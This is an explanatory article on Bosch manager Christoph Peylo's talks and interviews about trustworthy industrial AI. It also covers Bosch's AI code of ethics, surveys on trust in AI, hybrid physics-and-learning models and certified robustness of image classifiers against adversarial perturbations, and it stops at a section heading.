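# Christoph Peylo's talks and interviews on trustworthy and safe industrial AI

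## Christoph Peylo's work at Bosch and the record of his public statements

Christoph Peylo is a computer scientist and manager at Robert Bosch GmbH, the German engineering group that makes car components, household appliances and factory equipment. He joined Bosch in 2017 to set up its AI research centre, later led a project called Digital Trust, and went on to head the group's cybersecurity. In talks and interviews he argues that manufacturers have to build trust in digital products because it does not arise by itself, and that AI in machines and vehicles must be safe, secure, robust and explainable.

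### Career and outside roles

IAPP's *Christoph Peylo*, a speaker biography from an international association of privacy professionals, gives the fullest account of his career. Peylo studied computer science, computational linguistics and AI, and earned a doctorate in AI. He held jobs ranging from software engineer to managing director of a software company before he moved to Deutsche Telekom in 2006. There he worked at the company's Berlin laboratories and at T-Systems, its IT services arm, and for a time ran a Telekom start-up that developed a secure mobile phone. The phone used a bare-metal hypervisor, software that runs directly on the hardware and splits one device into separate virtual machines, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. He came to Bosch with experience in both AI and security, and his later statements repeatedly connect the two.

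The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI) dates from 1 January 2017, according to the Bosch factsheet *Research on artificial intelligence*. Bosch planned to invest some 300 million euros in it by 2021, and at the time of the factsheet about 150 people worked at its four sites in Renningen near Stuttgart, Bengaluru, Sunnyvale and Pittsburgh. Much of their data came from sensors, such as parking sensors, and the intended uses included automated driving and predicting when factory machines would need maintenance. According to his IAPP biography, Peylo joined Bosch to set up the centre. The caption to a Bosch press photograph, *Christoph Peylo*, names him as its global head.

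It is not clear when he left that post. By October 2022 he was senior vice president for the Digital Trust project, which IAPP describes as meant to ensure that Bosch's AI products are trustworthy. The same biography names him as both head of that project and Chief Cyber Security Officer, with a worldwide team that protects Bosch's infrastructure, products and services. McKinsey's case study *Keeping companies safer by matching them with the right cybersecurity providers* also calls him the group's chief cybersecurity officer. Neither page is dated, but the biography lists a 2024 conference and the case study refers to 2025 as in the future, so they are decent evidence of his position around 2024. Whether he still holds it in 2026 is unconfirmed.

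His biography also lists four roles outside the company:

- The European Commission appointed him to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.
- He sat on the steering committee of the German standardization roadmap for AI, a national plan for the technical standards that the field needs.
- He is on the AI advisory board of Bitkom, the German digital industry's association.
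- He is a member of the board of managers of the Charter of Trust, a cybersecurity alliance of large companies.

Bosch became a member of the Charter of Trust through a merger. Siemens and eight partners had launched the Charter at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, and Bosch started its own body, the Digital Trust Forum, in Berlin in May 2019. The two merged under the Charter's name in March 2022, as Control Design's *Charter of Trust, Digital Trust Forum join forces for cybersecurity* (2022) reported. The enlarged alliance intended to give more attention to trustworthy AI.

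When Peylo cites the expert group's definition of trustworthy AI, he is citing a group he belonged to, so their agreement is not independent support for either's view. The group's text is also a compromise among many people, so it does not necessarily reflect his opinion on every point.

### The basic terms

Industrial AI means AI in physical products, machines and factories rather than in consumer software. The distinction is partly commercial for Bosch. In a brochure on German attitudes to AI, Bosch (2020) argued that Germany and Europe's opportunity lay in improving the exchange between machines and the physical world, and left imitating human behaviour to the big IT companies of the United States and China. The Internet of things (IoT) is the range of physical devices, from cars to thermostats, that connect to networks and exchange data.

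An automatic emergency brake illustrates the four properties that Peylo asks of such systems. Safety means that the system does not harm people or their surroundings, for instance by stopping a car on a motorway without cause. Security means that it resists deliberate attacks, such as a forged command sent to the brake over a network. Robustness means that it keeps working correctly when inputs or conditions change, as when snow covers the road or dirt covers a sensor. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why the system braked or did not.

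Bosch has been fairly frank that current technology falls short on robustness and explainability. *Deep Learning*, a page on the Bosch research centre's website, describes modern deep learning systems (large neural networks that learn from data) as often brittle outside the laboratory and typically unexplainable. It lists both among the deficiencies that make these systems a poor fit for the company's own tasks.

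### What Peylo has said in public

Peylo's published words are few. In order of date, as far as the dates can be established, the record runs as follows.

- June 2018, a prepared statement. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018), a press release, announced BCAI's laboratory in Pittsburgh. Bosch planned a team of up to 20 AI experts there by the end of 2019 and promised the university more than $8 million for research through 2023. It also hired Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on making machine learning robust, as chief scientist in AI. Peylo's contribution is two sentences long. He called the university a pillar of BCAI's mission "to develop safe, robust and secure AI for Bosch products and services".
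- Late 2018, a conference appearance. Bosch's *Artificial intelligence*, another press release, names him among the speakers at AI CON, a symposium in Renningen for 200 or more experts that BCAI organized with the research alliance Cyber Valley. The release quotes other people and not him, and no transcript or recording of his talk has come to light.
- October 2022, a set of slides. Peylo (2022), in *Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance*, sets out his case for building trust in digital products and presents an AI trust label that Bosch and Siemens developed with the German electrical engineering association VDE and other partners. The text survives in full.
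- Probably around 2022, an interview. CyberCompare's *Christoph Peylo* welcomed him to the advisory board of CyberCompare, a service that helps organizations buy cybersecurity. The page is undated, but it gives him the title "SVP Digital Trust", which matches the 2022 slides.
- Around June 2024, a conference talk. The title was "From Design to Launch: Implementing AI Governance at Scale", and the occasion was the IAPP's AI Governance Global conference, which took place in Brussels according to Transcend's *4 Lessons You Need To Know from IAPP AI Governance Global 2024* (2024). The IAPP offered speakers' presentations for download after the event, but only the title of Peylo's has surfaced. It is evidence that he spoke about running AI governance in a large organization, and no evidence of what he recommended.
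- Undated, a one-sentence endorsement. In the McKinsey case study he calls CyberCompare "a unique and valuable service to external customers and Bosch units".

The slides name two events. The cover refers to Baden-Württemberg's strategic dialogue for the automotive sector and to a session on the cybersecurity of the digital car. The footer on the later pages reads "VDE Quality Summit" and gives the date 31 October 2022. Peylo may have shown the same deck twice or reused an old template, and the date may apply to only one of the events. What he said at either is unknown. The slides also have a Bosch copyright notice and the company's project code, so they show what Peylo was prepared to present on Bosch's behalf, which may be narrower than his own views.

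The interview is livelier and is the best source for how he thinks about security, but it is friendly, and the interviewer never pressed him. Enterprise IoT Insights' *Bosch launches its cybersecurity procurement platform in the UK* (2022) described CyberCompare as Bosch's own platform, and McKinsey calls it a Bosch subsidiary, so the interviewer worked for a sister company that had just taken Peylo on as an adviser. His praise for the service in the McKinsey study is not independent either.

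Peylo told CyberCompare that he got into security because an intruder broke into a system for which he was responsible. He happened to be online and could watch the intruder. When the intruder began to upload a compiler, which would have turned source code into programs the machine could run, Peylo cut the connection, and he and his colleagues then set up a new system. The intruder had got in through a vulnerability that they had not patched promptly, a known kind of negligence. He says he has taken updates very seriously ever since.

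In the interview, he mainly argues that cybersecurity is more than a new name for IT security. He says networked and non-networked things can no longer be cleanly separated, and gives the example of a safe with an ordinary combination lock. The safe has no network connection, but an attacker who has taken over the camera of a smart television in the same room can watch the owner open it. The example suits a company like Bosch because it shows that each connected product could be a hazard to the objects around it, including those another firm made decades ago.

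Peylo finds AI exciting and mostly welcome in everyday products, but he says it does not make their security, resilience and reliability easier to ensure. He also says it can help protect products and reduce complexity. He does not say which effect is larger or how to measure it.

Peylo is more definite about attackers. He says professional criminals use the same scalable platforms and services as legitimate digital businesses, so each further attack costs them very little. He doubts that banning ransom payments or cryptocurrency trading would achieve much, because such bans are hard to enforce across borders. He prefers measures that make attacks harder to scale, since there would be fewer attackers if every attack cost more. This economic argument is sensible, but a ransom ban would also weaken the incentive to attack by lowering what an attack earns, and Peylo addresses only whether governments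 could enforce one.

The list of properties changes somewhat from one document to the next. Peylo's statement of June 2018 lists safe, robust and secure AI, but not explainability. A few months later, in the AI CON release, Bosch's research president Thomas Kropf spoke of AI that is "safe, robust, and explainable", without mentioning security. All four words appear on Peylo's 2022 slides and in the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's description of itself on its website. A press office's choice of adjectives may mean little, but the omission of security from Bosch's best-known statement on AI is odd for a maker of connected devices.

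### Bosch's code of ethics for AI

That statement is the code of ethics that Bosch presented in February 2020 at its annual IoT conference in Berlin. Bosch set it out in a press release, *AI code of ethics*, and a short summary, *In brief*. Volkmar Denner, then chief executive, and Michael Bolle, the chief digital and technology officer, speak for the code. Neither document mentions Peylo, and no known source credits him with writing it. The code is still relevant to his work because it sets out for Bosch's developers what the company expects of AI products, and BCAI's website reprints its guidelines. Bosch wanted all its products to contain AI or be made with its help by 2025, and it planned to train 20,000 employees in AI within two years, with the code as part of the course.

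The code has five principles. AI products should reflect the company's slogan "Invented for life", which Bosch explains as combining innovation with social responsibility. AI should not make decisions that affect people unless a human acts as arbiter. Products should be safe, robust and explainable. They should also deserve trust, which Bosch considers one of its fundamental values. Developers should obey the law and be guided by ethical principles.

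The summary adds criteria for judging a product. The product has to comply with the laws of the countries for which Bosch made it, and neither the product nor its use should violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A lawyer could assess a product against these two criteria. It should also conform to Bosch's corporate values, inspire enthusiasm, improve the quality of life and conserve natural resources, but an assessor would have much less basis for judging these.

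As its one example of "red lines," Bosch says it will not allow an AI to subject the lives of individuals or groups to a trade-off. The obvious application, though the summary does not state it, is a car whose software must select whom to hit in an unavoidable collision. Such a ban rules out software that ranks potential victims but leaves open what the car should do instead.

The most concrete part of the code concerns human control, for which Bosch distinguishes three arrangements.

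- Human-in-command: the AI is purely a tool, and people decide when and how to use its results. Bosch's example is software that helps someone to classify objects or organisms.
- Human-in-the-loop: the system makes decisions by itself, but a person can override them at any time. A driver who intervenes while a parking assistant steers the car is in this position.
- Human-on-the-loop: engineers fix the parameters for a decision during development, and the system then decides alone. Bosch's example is emergency braking. Afterwards engineers test whether the system stayed within its parameters, and they adjust these if necessary. The summary adds that people affected by a decision can ask for a review.

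Emergency braking fits poorly with the principle that no AI should decide about people without a human arbiter. Bosch says in the press release that a person cannot intervene in the braking decision, and the decision whether to brake affects the people in and around the car. Bosch reconciles the two by counting the engineer's earlier choice of parameters and the later check as human control. This is reasonable for a brake, which is there for moments when the driver reacts too late. But it stretches the meaning of "arbiter", because an engineer who sets a threshold decides a whole class of situations in advance and never sees the particular one in which somebody gets hurt. The right to a review is also less useful here than for a decision that can be reversed, such as a rejected application, because a review cannot undo a crash.

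Human control was also a matter of public relations. For its 2018 AI CON release, Bosch commissioned a survey of 1,022 people in Germany, in which 85 percent had no clear picture of what AI was already being used for. Bolle responded that companies had to show people the benefits to foster acceptance, and to get across that humans would be in control. Little more than a year later, human control was the leading principle of the code, and Denner gave the goal as "that people should trust our AI-based products". A company can reach that goal by making its products more reliable or its customers less worried, and the three forms of control help make products more reliable only if someone can verify them. For the emergency brake, that means recording what the sensors measured and being able to reconstruct why the software acted on it.

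## Why Peylo says trust in digital products has to be built

Digital trust, as Peylo and Bosch use the term, is justified confidence in a digital product over its whole life. Peylo sets out his case for building it on two of his 2022 slides, mostly in bullet points, and leaves some of the connecting steps to the listener. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The digital world has no "natural trust".
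2. Trust needs assurance, which comes from legitimation or from experience over time. Both need structure.
3. The digital world changes constantly, so experience with a product gives only weak assurance about its future.
4. Legislation and standards are the formal ways in which a society expresses its expectations.
5. Therefore digital trust needs active work, for each product separately and over the product's whole life.

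Peylo writes that the digital world is under constant change and calls it "extremely brittle", but he does not say that this weakens the assurance experience gives. That is an inference. The step is necessary to his argument, because otherwise a manufacturer could simply wait for customers to get used to its products. He also does not define legitimation, which most naturally means approval by a recognized authority, through a law, a standard or a certificate.

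### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a product, while trustworthiness is a property of the product. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for instance by relying on its output, because one expects it to work well. People may expect this even of a system that works badly.

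Trust in AI can be too high or too low. In their survey, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (Tan and Hoffmann, 2026) describes what may be the opposite error. Tan and Hoffmann, who work in research at the engineering group ABB, write that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch a system off the first time it produces false output they cannot explain. If the system catches more faults than the staff would catch without it, switching it off makes the plant less safe. Tan and Hoffmann give no figures, so their claim is best taken as a practitioners' observation.

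A company can raise trust through advertising without improving its product, or improve the product without customers noticing. "Justified confidence" requires both a sound product and people who have good reason to think it sound. Peylo's argument is much stronger as an account of what gives people good reason to trust a product than as a description of how they feel about it.

### How the premises hold up

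The claim that there is no natural trust is doubtful as a description of people. Gillespie and colleagues found that 46 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, while 83 percent knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. The share willing to trust ranged from about a quarter in Finland to 79 percent in Nigeria. Many people evidently trust AI without knowing of any formal assurance.

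The claim is more plausible if it means that nobody has good reason to trust a digital product by default. But then it also applies to brake pads, which people trust because of a long history of testing, inspection and recalls. Thomas Kropf of Bosch made this connection in the University of Stuttgart interview *Professor Thomas Kropf*, describing digital trust as the company's existing quality promise carried over to the digital sphere. Peylo likewise calls digital trust the counterpart of the core values of the non-digital world.

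In slides for VDE, Bosch's partner on the trust label, Hallensleben (2023) lists several sources of trust besides legitimation and experience, including what the majority seems to believe, trust passed on from someone else, and simply wanting to trust. Some of these explain why people trust but are not good reasons to trust, so Peylo's shorter list is defensible as an account of justified trust.

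Formal approval seems to matter to people. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 84 percent of respondents said laws or policies on responsible use would make them more willing to trust an AI system, and 83 percent chose adherence to international standards. Assurance by an independent third party came last of the eight options, at 74 percent. The question was hypothetical, so the answers don't show what people would do in a shop.

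The premise about constant change is the strongest, at least for AI. As Tan and Hoffmann point out, industrial customers are used to systems that run predictably for five to ten years or longer. AI's output varies, and its behaviour over a product's lifetime is uncertain. An update can change behaviour that a customer has spent years getting to know, and a new method of attack can make a product less secure even if nobody has changed it.

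Experience is still useful here. Customers who have received prompt, harmless updates from a manufacturer for ten years have some evidence about the next one, even if the product is no longer the one they bought. Manufacturers also keep a product secure by changing it, as Peylo learned from the intruder in his own system. Customers need a record of versions, faults and repairs, which may be what Peylo means when he writes that experience needs structure.

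Law expresses society's expectations imperfectly. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of respondents thought AI regulation necessary, but only 43 percent thought existing rules and safeguards adequate. In Germany, the share who thought them adequate fell from 41 percent in 2022 to 31 percent in 2024. Standards are weaker evidence of society's expectations because companies help write them, as Bosch did with the standard behind the trust label. A standard may reflect what manufacturers can deliver as much as what the public wants.

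The conclusion that each product needs its own case gets support from a survey of 1,000 people that Bosch published in 2020. Respondents chose whether they would sooner trust a human or an AI in various settings:

| Setting | Would sooner trust AI | Would sooner trust a human |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 57% | 11% |
| Building cars | 49% | 17% |
| Building aircraft | 39% | 22% |
| Health problems | 10% | 65% |
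| Care of the old and sick | 6% | 77% |
| Personnel decisions | 6% | 79% |

A single figure for "trust in AI" would hide nearly all of this. However, the question on cars was about building them, and someone who trusts a welding robot may not trust software to steer a car.

### Four security experts and what their remarks show about AI

Peylo quotes four people to support the claim that trust in the IoT is broken. The quotes are "unsecurable" (2010) from Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA); "indefensible" (2011) from Keith Alexander, a former NSA director; "hopeless" (2012) from the cryptographer Ron Rivest; and "lousy IoT security" (2019) from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Peylo gives no source or context for any of the quotes.

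According to Federal News Network's *Gen. Alexander* (2012), Alexander was talking about the US Defense Department's networks. He called them not defensible and had a plan to fix them. Only Schneier's remark mentions the IoT. Inglis's and Rivest's remarks could apply to almost any computer system.

Even if accurate, the four remarks are only about resistance to attack. They are relevant to AI in a car or a factory because AI software runs on networked computers and inherits their weaknesses. But they aren't evidence of whether a camera system recognizes a pedestrian in fog, or whether anyone can find out why it failed to, since even a perfectly secured system can make that mistake. Peylo also uses these expert judgements of trustworthiness to support a claim about trust, which would need evidence about users.

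The survey by Gillespie and colleagues provides some such evidence for AI. In it, 85 percent of respondents were concerned about cybersecurity risks from AI, more than about any other risk listed, and 44 percent said they had experienced or observed such problems. Peylo is therefore probably right that poor security damages trust in AI, though his quotations don't establish it.

### When a defect looks like bad intent

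On a slide specifically about AI, Peylo links "Imperfect AI leading to unethical behavior" to "Intended unethical behavior" with the words "Recognized as". He doesn't explain the link, but he most likely means that people harmed by a technical defect mistake it for deliberate wrongdoing.

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users more often than other people because its training data included few wheelchair users. The engineers meant no harm, but a wheelchair user may reasonably conclude that the manufacturer didn't care. They would then distrust the company's other products too, which they might not do after an ordinary fault. If this is Peylo's point, it is a good argument for explainability, because a manufacturer that can trace the failure to the training data can show what went wrong and fix it.

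Peylo may instead have meant the slide as a mild complaint that lawmakers were treating faults and deliberate misuse alike. According to the caption below, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for AI regulation widened both the term "risk" and the definition of AI.

On either interpretation, the contrast leaves out negligence. A company that never tested its detector on wheelchair users did not intend the resulting defect, but it is still to blame. Many of the cases that matter most for trust probably involve negligence, and explaining the defect would confirm that the company was at fault.

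### Whether people have to trust AI to use it

Bosch gives a commercial reason for building trust. In *Beneficial AI*, a speech at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, Bolle and Mansuetti (2020) argued that Bosch had to work on people's trust as well as on the technology, because AI could not succeed for long without that trust. According to Bosch's 2020 brochure, users' acceptance determines how widely AI gets used. Peylo's slides do not contain this claim, although it would explain why a manufacturer should pay for the work he calls for.

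Bosch's own surveys cannot test it.

- **2018.** The market research institute Innofact ran the AI CON survey of 1,022 people in October, among 18- to 69-year-olds. In the results that Bosch released, 67 percent expected manufacturing and mobility to benefit greatly from AI, and half could imagine working with a robot that took over routine chores. These are expectations, and the release has no figures on trust or on use.
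- **2020.** The research firm GIM questioned 1,000 adults in Germany online in August. Of the respondents, 53 percent viewed AI positively and 36 percent negatively. Among those most familiar with AI 81 percent were positive, and among the least familiar 27 percent. Bosch presented this under a heading that promised more trust through more information. But frequent use of AI applications was part of the definition of familiarity, so enthusiasts may simply have used AI more and read more about it.
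- **2025.** For its *Tech Compass 2025*, Bosch had GIM survey 11,030 people in seven countries in October 2024. Of those who answered the question about work, 53 percent used AI tools there at least rarely. AI came first both among technologies expected to make a particularly positive contribution to society (43 percent) and among the biggest threats to it (34 percent). GIM did not tell respondents that Bosch was the client, according to Bosch's *Growing acceptance of artificial intelligence in Germany*, which removes one source of bias. The survey had no question about trust in AI.

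Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with samples matched to each country's population by age, gender and region. The University of Melbourne team ran the study independently of Bosch, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded it. Sixty-six percent of respondents used AI regularly, which could mean as little as once every few months, and 46 percent were willing to trust it.

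People who trusted AI used it more. The correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, which leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in use unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show whether trust leads to use, since people may come to trust a tool by using it.

The changes over time are harder to reconcile with Bosch's claim. In the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 percent. Of the employees who never used AI at work, 58 percent said this was because it was not helpful, required or used in their jobs. Only 12 percent cited distrust, although the figure was 15 to 20 percent in several rich countries.

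Software developers show the same pattern. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reported rising use and falling trust among more than 49,000 respondents. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76 to 84 percent in a year, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43 to 33 percent. Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels (Waters, 2026), so its most active users were probably overrepresented.

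The simple claim that people won't use AI they distrust is false for office software and chatbots. The long-run version could still be true, since two years is a short time.

It could also be true of industrial AI, which these surveys barely cover. Among employees who used AI at work, only 12 percent used robots or other physical autonomous systems. A developer can test code before using it, but a driver can't test an emergency brake's decision before the car acts on it, and so has more reason to want assurance beforehand. But the driver may never have chosen the system, and a pedestrian in front of the car certainly didn't. A sale often depends on the trust of a carmaker or a plant manager, which no survey of the general public measures.

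If people keep using AI they distrust, sales are poor evidence that a product deserves trust. The manufacturer also has less commercial reason to improve the product, because wary customers buy it anyway. This would weaken Bosch's business case and strengthen Peylo's appeal to legislation, since a law can require what customers don't enforce by refusing to buy.

### Reputation and regulation

Tan and Hoffmann, who work in the industry, largely concede the sceptic's point that companies talk about trust to look good and avoid regulation. They write that AI ethics efforts by companies and industry groups shared the goals of winning customers' trust, presenting the company to society as trustworthy, and preventing regulation, or at least "unnecessary" regulation. Most of the guidelines they discuss date from 2017 to 2019, shortly before Bosch's code of ethics.

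Some of Bosch's statements fit the description. In his foreword to Bosch's 2020 brochure, Michael Bolle wrote that providers must create trust by committing to clear ethical limits, but a company can announce such a commitment without proving that it keeps it. In a release on a later Bosch survey, from fall 2025, board member Tanja Rückert called for worldwide rules for trustworthy AI and also warned against overregulation. A company could hold that view sincerely, but a company that just wanted the lightest possible rules would say the same thing.

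In his slides, Peylo places the Commission's risk-based proposal under the heading "Efforts for Re-Establishing Trust", and he treats tougher security law as a response to a real failure. In his argument, legislation is one way to build trust, so the argument would poorly suit a company that merely wanted to avoid regulation.

The reply is only partly convincing. By October 2022 the Commission's proposal was eighteen months old and some law was likely, so Bosch gave up little by accepting it. A company can also welcome a law while working to shape the standards that determine what it requires in practice. Bosch's motives are probably mixed, but they matter less if outsiders can check its products and publish the failures they find. Peylo does not specify in his slides who would do the checking.

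## What safe, robust and explainable AI requires in factories and vehicles

Near the end of his 2022 slides, Peylo writes that "Industrial AI is safe, secure, robust and explainable". The line appears under a title about efficiency gains, next to a short list of what he has in mind: industrial applications, physical products and machines, and hybrid models, which combine engineering knowledge with learning from data. He gives no evidence that industrial AI already has these qualities. Four years earlier, in Carnegie Mellon University's press release, he had said that BCAI had a mission to develop safe, robust and secure AI. The earlier wording is better because it treats these qualities as requirements still to be met, and Bosch's own researchers call deep learning brittle and hard to explain.

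### One camera, four properties

A car might use a camera to read speed-limit signs and set the cruise control to match. If the manufacturer cryptographically signs every software update and authenticates all messages on the car's internal network, the system is fairly secure, because an outsider would struggle to tamper with it. But if the engineers trained it only on clean signs in daylight, it may read 80 as 30 on a wet evening, so it is not robust. Another manufacturer's system might read signs correctly in any weather and still install updates from anyone, which would make it robust but insecure.

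Suppose the first car brakes hard on a motorway because of the misread sign. Its log contains the picture, the number 30 and the braking command, so engineers can explain the event completely. The explanation can help prevent later accidents, but the driver behind may still crash into the car. A system can also be safe without being robust. Software that ignores unclear signs and leaves the speed to the driver harms nobody, but it doesn't help on wet evenings.

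If somebody puts a sticker on the sign to make the camera misread it, that is an attack and therefore a matter of security. Authentication doesn't help, because the camera sends a genuine picture of a doctored sign, so the defence has to come from robustness. Peylo's example of the hacked television camera and the unconnected safe, from his interview with CyberCompare, similarly shows that a manufacturer cannot assess a product's security by looking at the product alone. Road signs have no network connection either, and the carmaker does not control them.

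Peylo said that AI can help to protect products but gave no example. One example would be software that learns the normal traffic on a car's internal network and raises an alarm when that traffic changes.

Peylo also said that people are better equipped for "haptic dangers", ones they can touch, than for unpatched systems, passwords under keyboards and insufficiently tested software. He wants those risks explained in terms people understand. This seems right for the camera, because drivers can hear worn brake pads but can't tell from the feel of a car that its sign reader fails at dusk. He overstates the contrast, since people also misjudge many physical dangers, including their own speed. Still, the difference is a reason to explain a system's limits to its users, as well as its failures to engineers.

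### Hybrid models

Peylo's slide names hybrid models just before the four properties, presumably because he sees them as a way to get there. Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024), in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*, describe several ways to build one. All three work at BCAI. Their simplest design, the delta model, adds a learned correction D to a physical model P:

H(x) = P(x) + D(x)

One of their textbook equations is a convenient choice for P. It gives the height of a stone thrown straight up as h₀ + v₀t − ½gt², where h₀ is the starting height, v₀ the starting speed, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity.

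1. The stone leaves the hand at a height of 1.5 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second. After one second, the equation gives 1.5 + 10 − 4.9 = 6.6 metres.
2. Suppose that in real throws the stone reaches only 6.3 metres, because the equation ignores air resistance. The error is −0.3 metres.
3. Engineers collect such errors for many speeds and times and train D to predict them.
4. For a new throw, they compute P, compute D and add the two.

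D only has to learn a small difference, which takes less data than learning the whole flight. Engineers can see how much of a prediction comes from physics and how much from the correction. They can also limit D so that it can never move the result by more than, say, half a metre.

Rudolph and colleagues demonstrated the design on simulated accelerometer data. They generated a slow oscillation from a known equation, added short random fluctuations and noise, and withheld all training data for a fifth of the period. The equation alone followed the slow oscillation but missed the fluctuations. A purely learned model did well where it had data, but its predictions fell back to zero in the gap. The hybrid model captured the fluctuations where it had data and followed the equation in the gap.

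This is a good illustration but a weak test, because the team built the data from the same two ingredients as the model. The good behaviour in the gap also depended on their choice of a Gaussian process, whose corrections return to zero far from its training data. A neural network may instead produce large, arbitrary corrections there and spoil a sound physical estimate. If the equation itself is wrong under new conditions, the learned model has no data with which to correct it.

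The way engineers add physical laws to a model affects its safety. If they build a law such as conservation of energy into the network's structure, its predictions cannot break that law. Penalizing violations during training is easier, but it does not guarantee that the model will obey the law in use.

Bosch is not quite consistent on whether hybrid models are easy to check. Its web page *Hybrid Modeling*, which presents the same three researchers as its experts, calls them "easier to validate". In their paper, the researchers count validation among the difficulties because the two parts contribute different kinds of error. Both are probably true, since an engineer can check the equation against theory, but the combined model needs its own tests.

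The approach suits machines whose physics is well understood. Rudolph and colleagues mention estimating the temperature of an electric motor's rotor, which is hard to measure directly, and detecting bearing faults from vibrations. In a car, physics can predict the stopping distance, but the approach helps much less with camera images because no equation describes what a pedestrian looks like.

### Randomized smoothing and the Pittsburgh laboratory

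BCAI supported a different line of research for perception. Under the 2018 agreement, Zico Kolter was to direct the Bosch-funded projects at Carnegie Mellon. In its press release, the university highlighted his work on provable resistance to adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a defence that comes with a proof. Kolter listed BCAI as an affiliation alongside the university, and Cohen had a BCAI grant. The method works on any image classifier:

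1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy, and return the answer that comes up most often.
3. From the votes, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

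Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A change to the image smaller than this radius cannot alter the majority answer.

The proof uses the fact that changing the image shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues showed that a change of size d lowers the winner's share from p to, at worst, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 can lower it from 90 to about 75 percent, and a change of 0.64 can lower it to 50 percent, where the winner can lose its majority. More noise raises σ but makes the copies harder to classify, so increasing the radius usually lowers accuracy.

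The team tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a radius of 0.5, it classified 49 percent of the images correctly with a certificate. The same classifier got 67 percent right with no attack and no certificate required. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

Later work has improved on this considerably. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues cleaned up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, before classifying them. Kolter was again a co-author with a BCAI affiliation. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues also trained the classifier on images that the diffusion model had cleaned up badly.

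| Work | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 | At radius 3.0 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 12% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71% | 54% | 13% | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 29% | 100 |

The last test used only 100 images, so the increase from 71 to 74 percent could easily be due to chance. The gain at radius 3.0 is less likely to be due to chance.

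The time certification takes is a problem for cars. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate, by a vote over 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about four metres. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time. It proposes a second network that predicts the outcome of the vote directly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid the vote by building networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. This gives a certificate without sampling, and they have scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters.

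### Fog, failed sensors and unfamiliar objects

A certificate covers every possible change to an image within its radius, but that radius is tiny compared with the changes a car meets on the road. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the image's colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 lets an attacker change one value by 163, or 1,000 values by about 5 each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Light fog that shifts each of them by 10 steps produces a change of about 15, more than twenty times the radius. If the sticker on the speed-limit sign alters 3,000 values by 100 steps each, the change is about 21, which is also outside the radius.

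A failed sensor causes a different problem. A black image is far outside the certified radius. A frozen image may be worse, because it is a normal picture of the road as it was, say, ten seconds ago, and its certificate would be valid.

The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, but for an unfamiliar object that answer can be wrong. A classifier with no category for an overturned lorry will abstain or return some other label, and that wrong label can have a large certified radius.

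Kolter acknowledged the gap between what such proofs cover and what happens in the world. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) tried to narrow it by training a network to generate realistic changes, using pairs of pictures such as the same scene under different lighting. They then certified other models against the whole range of changes the network could generate. This is much closer to what a car needs, but the guarantee depends on how well the network captures real changes. If the training pictures contain no dense fog, there is little reason to think the guarantee covers it.

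Robustness on the road still depends mostly on a radar next to the camera, self-tests that detect a dead sensor, and a lot of driving in bad weather. BCAI's research shows that the robustness in Peylo's mission statement was a serious scientific aim, but it doesn't establish that Bosch's products are robust. Bosch's public descriptions of its driving software do not mention certified robustness.

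### The factory and the road

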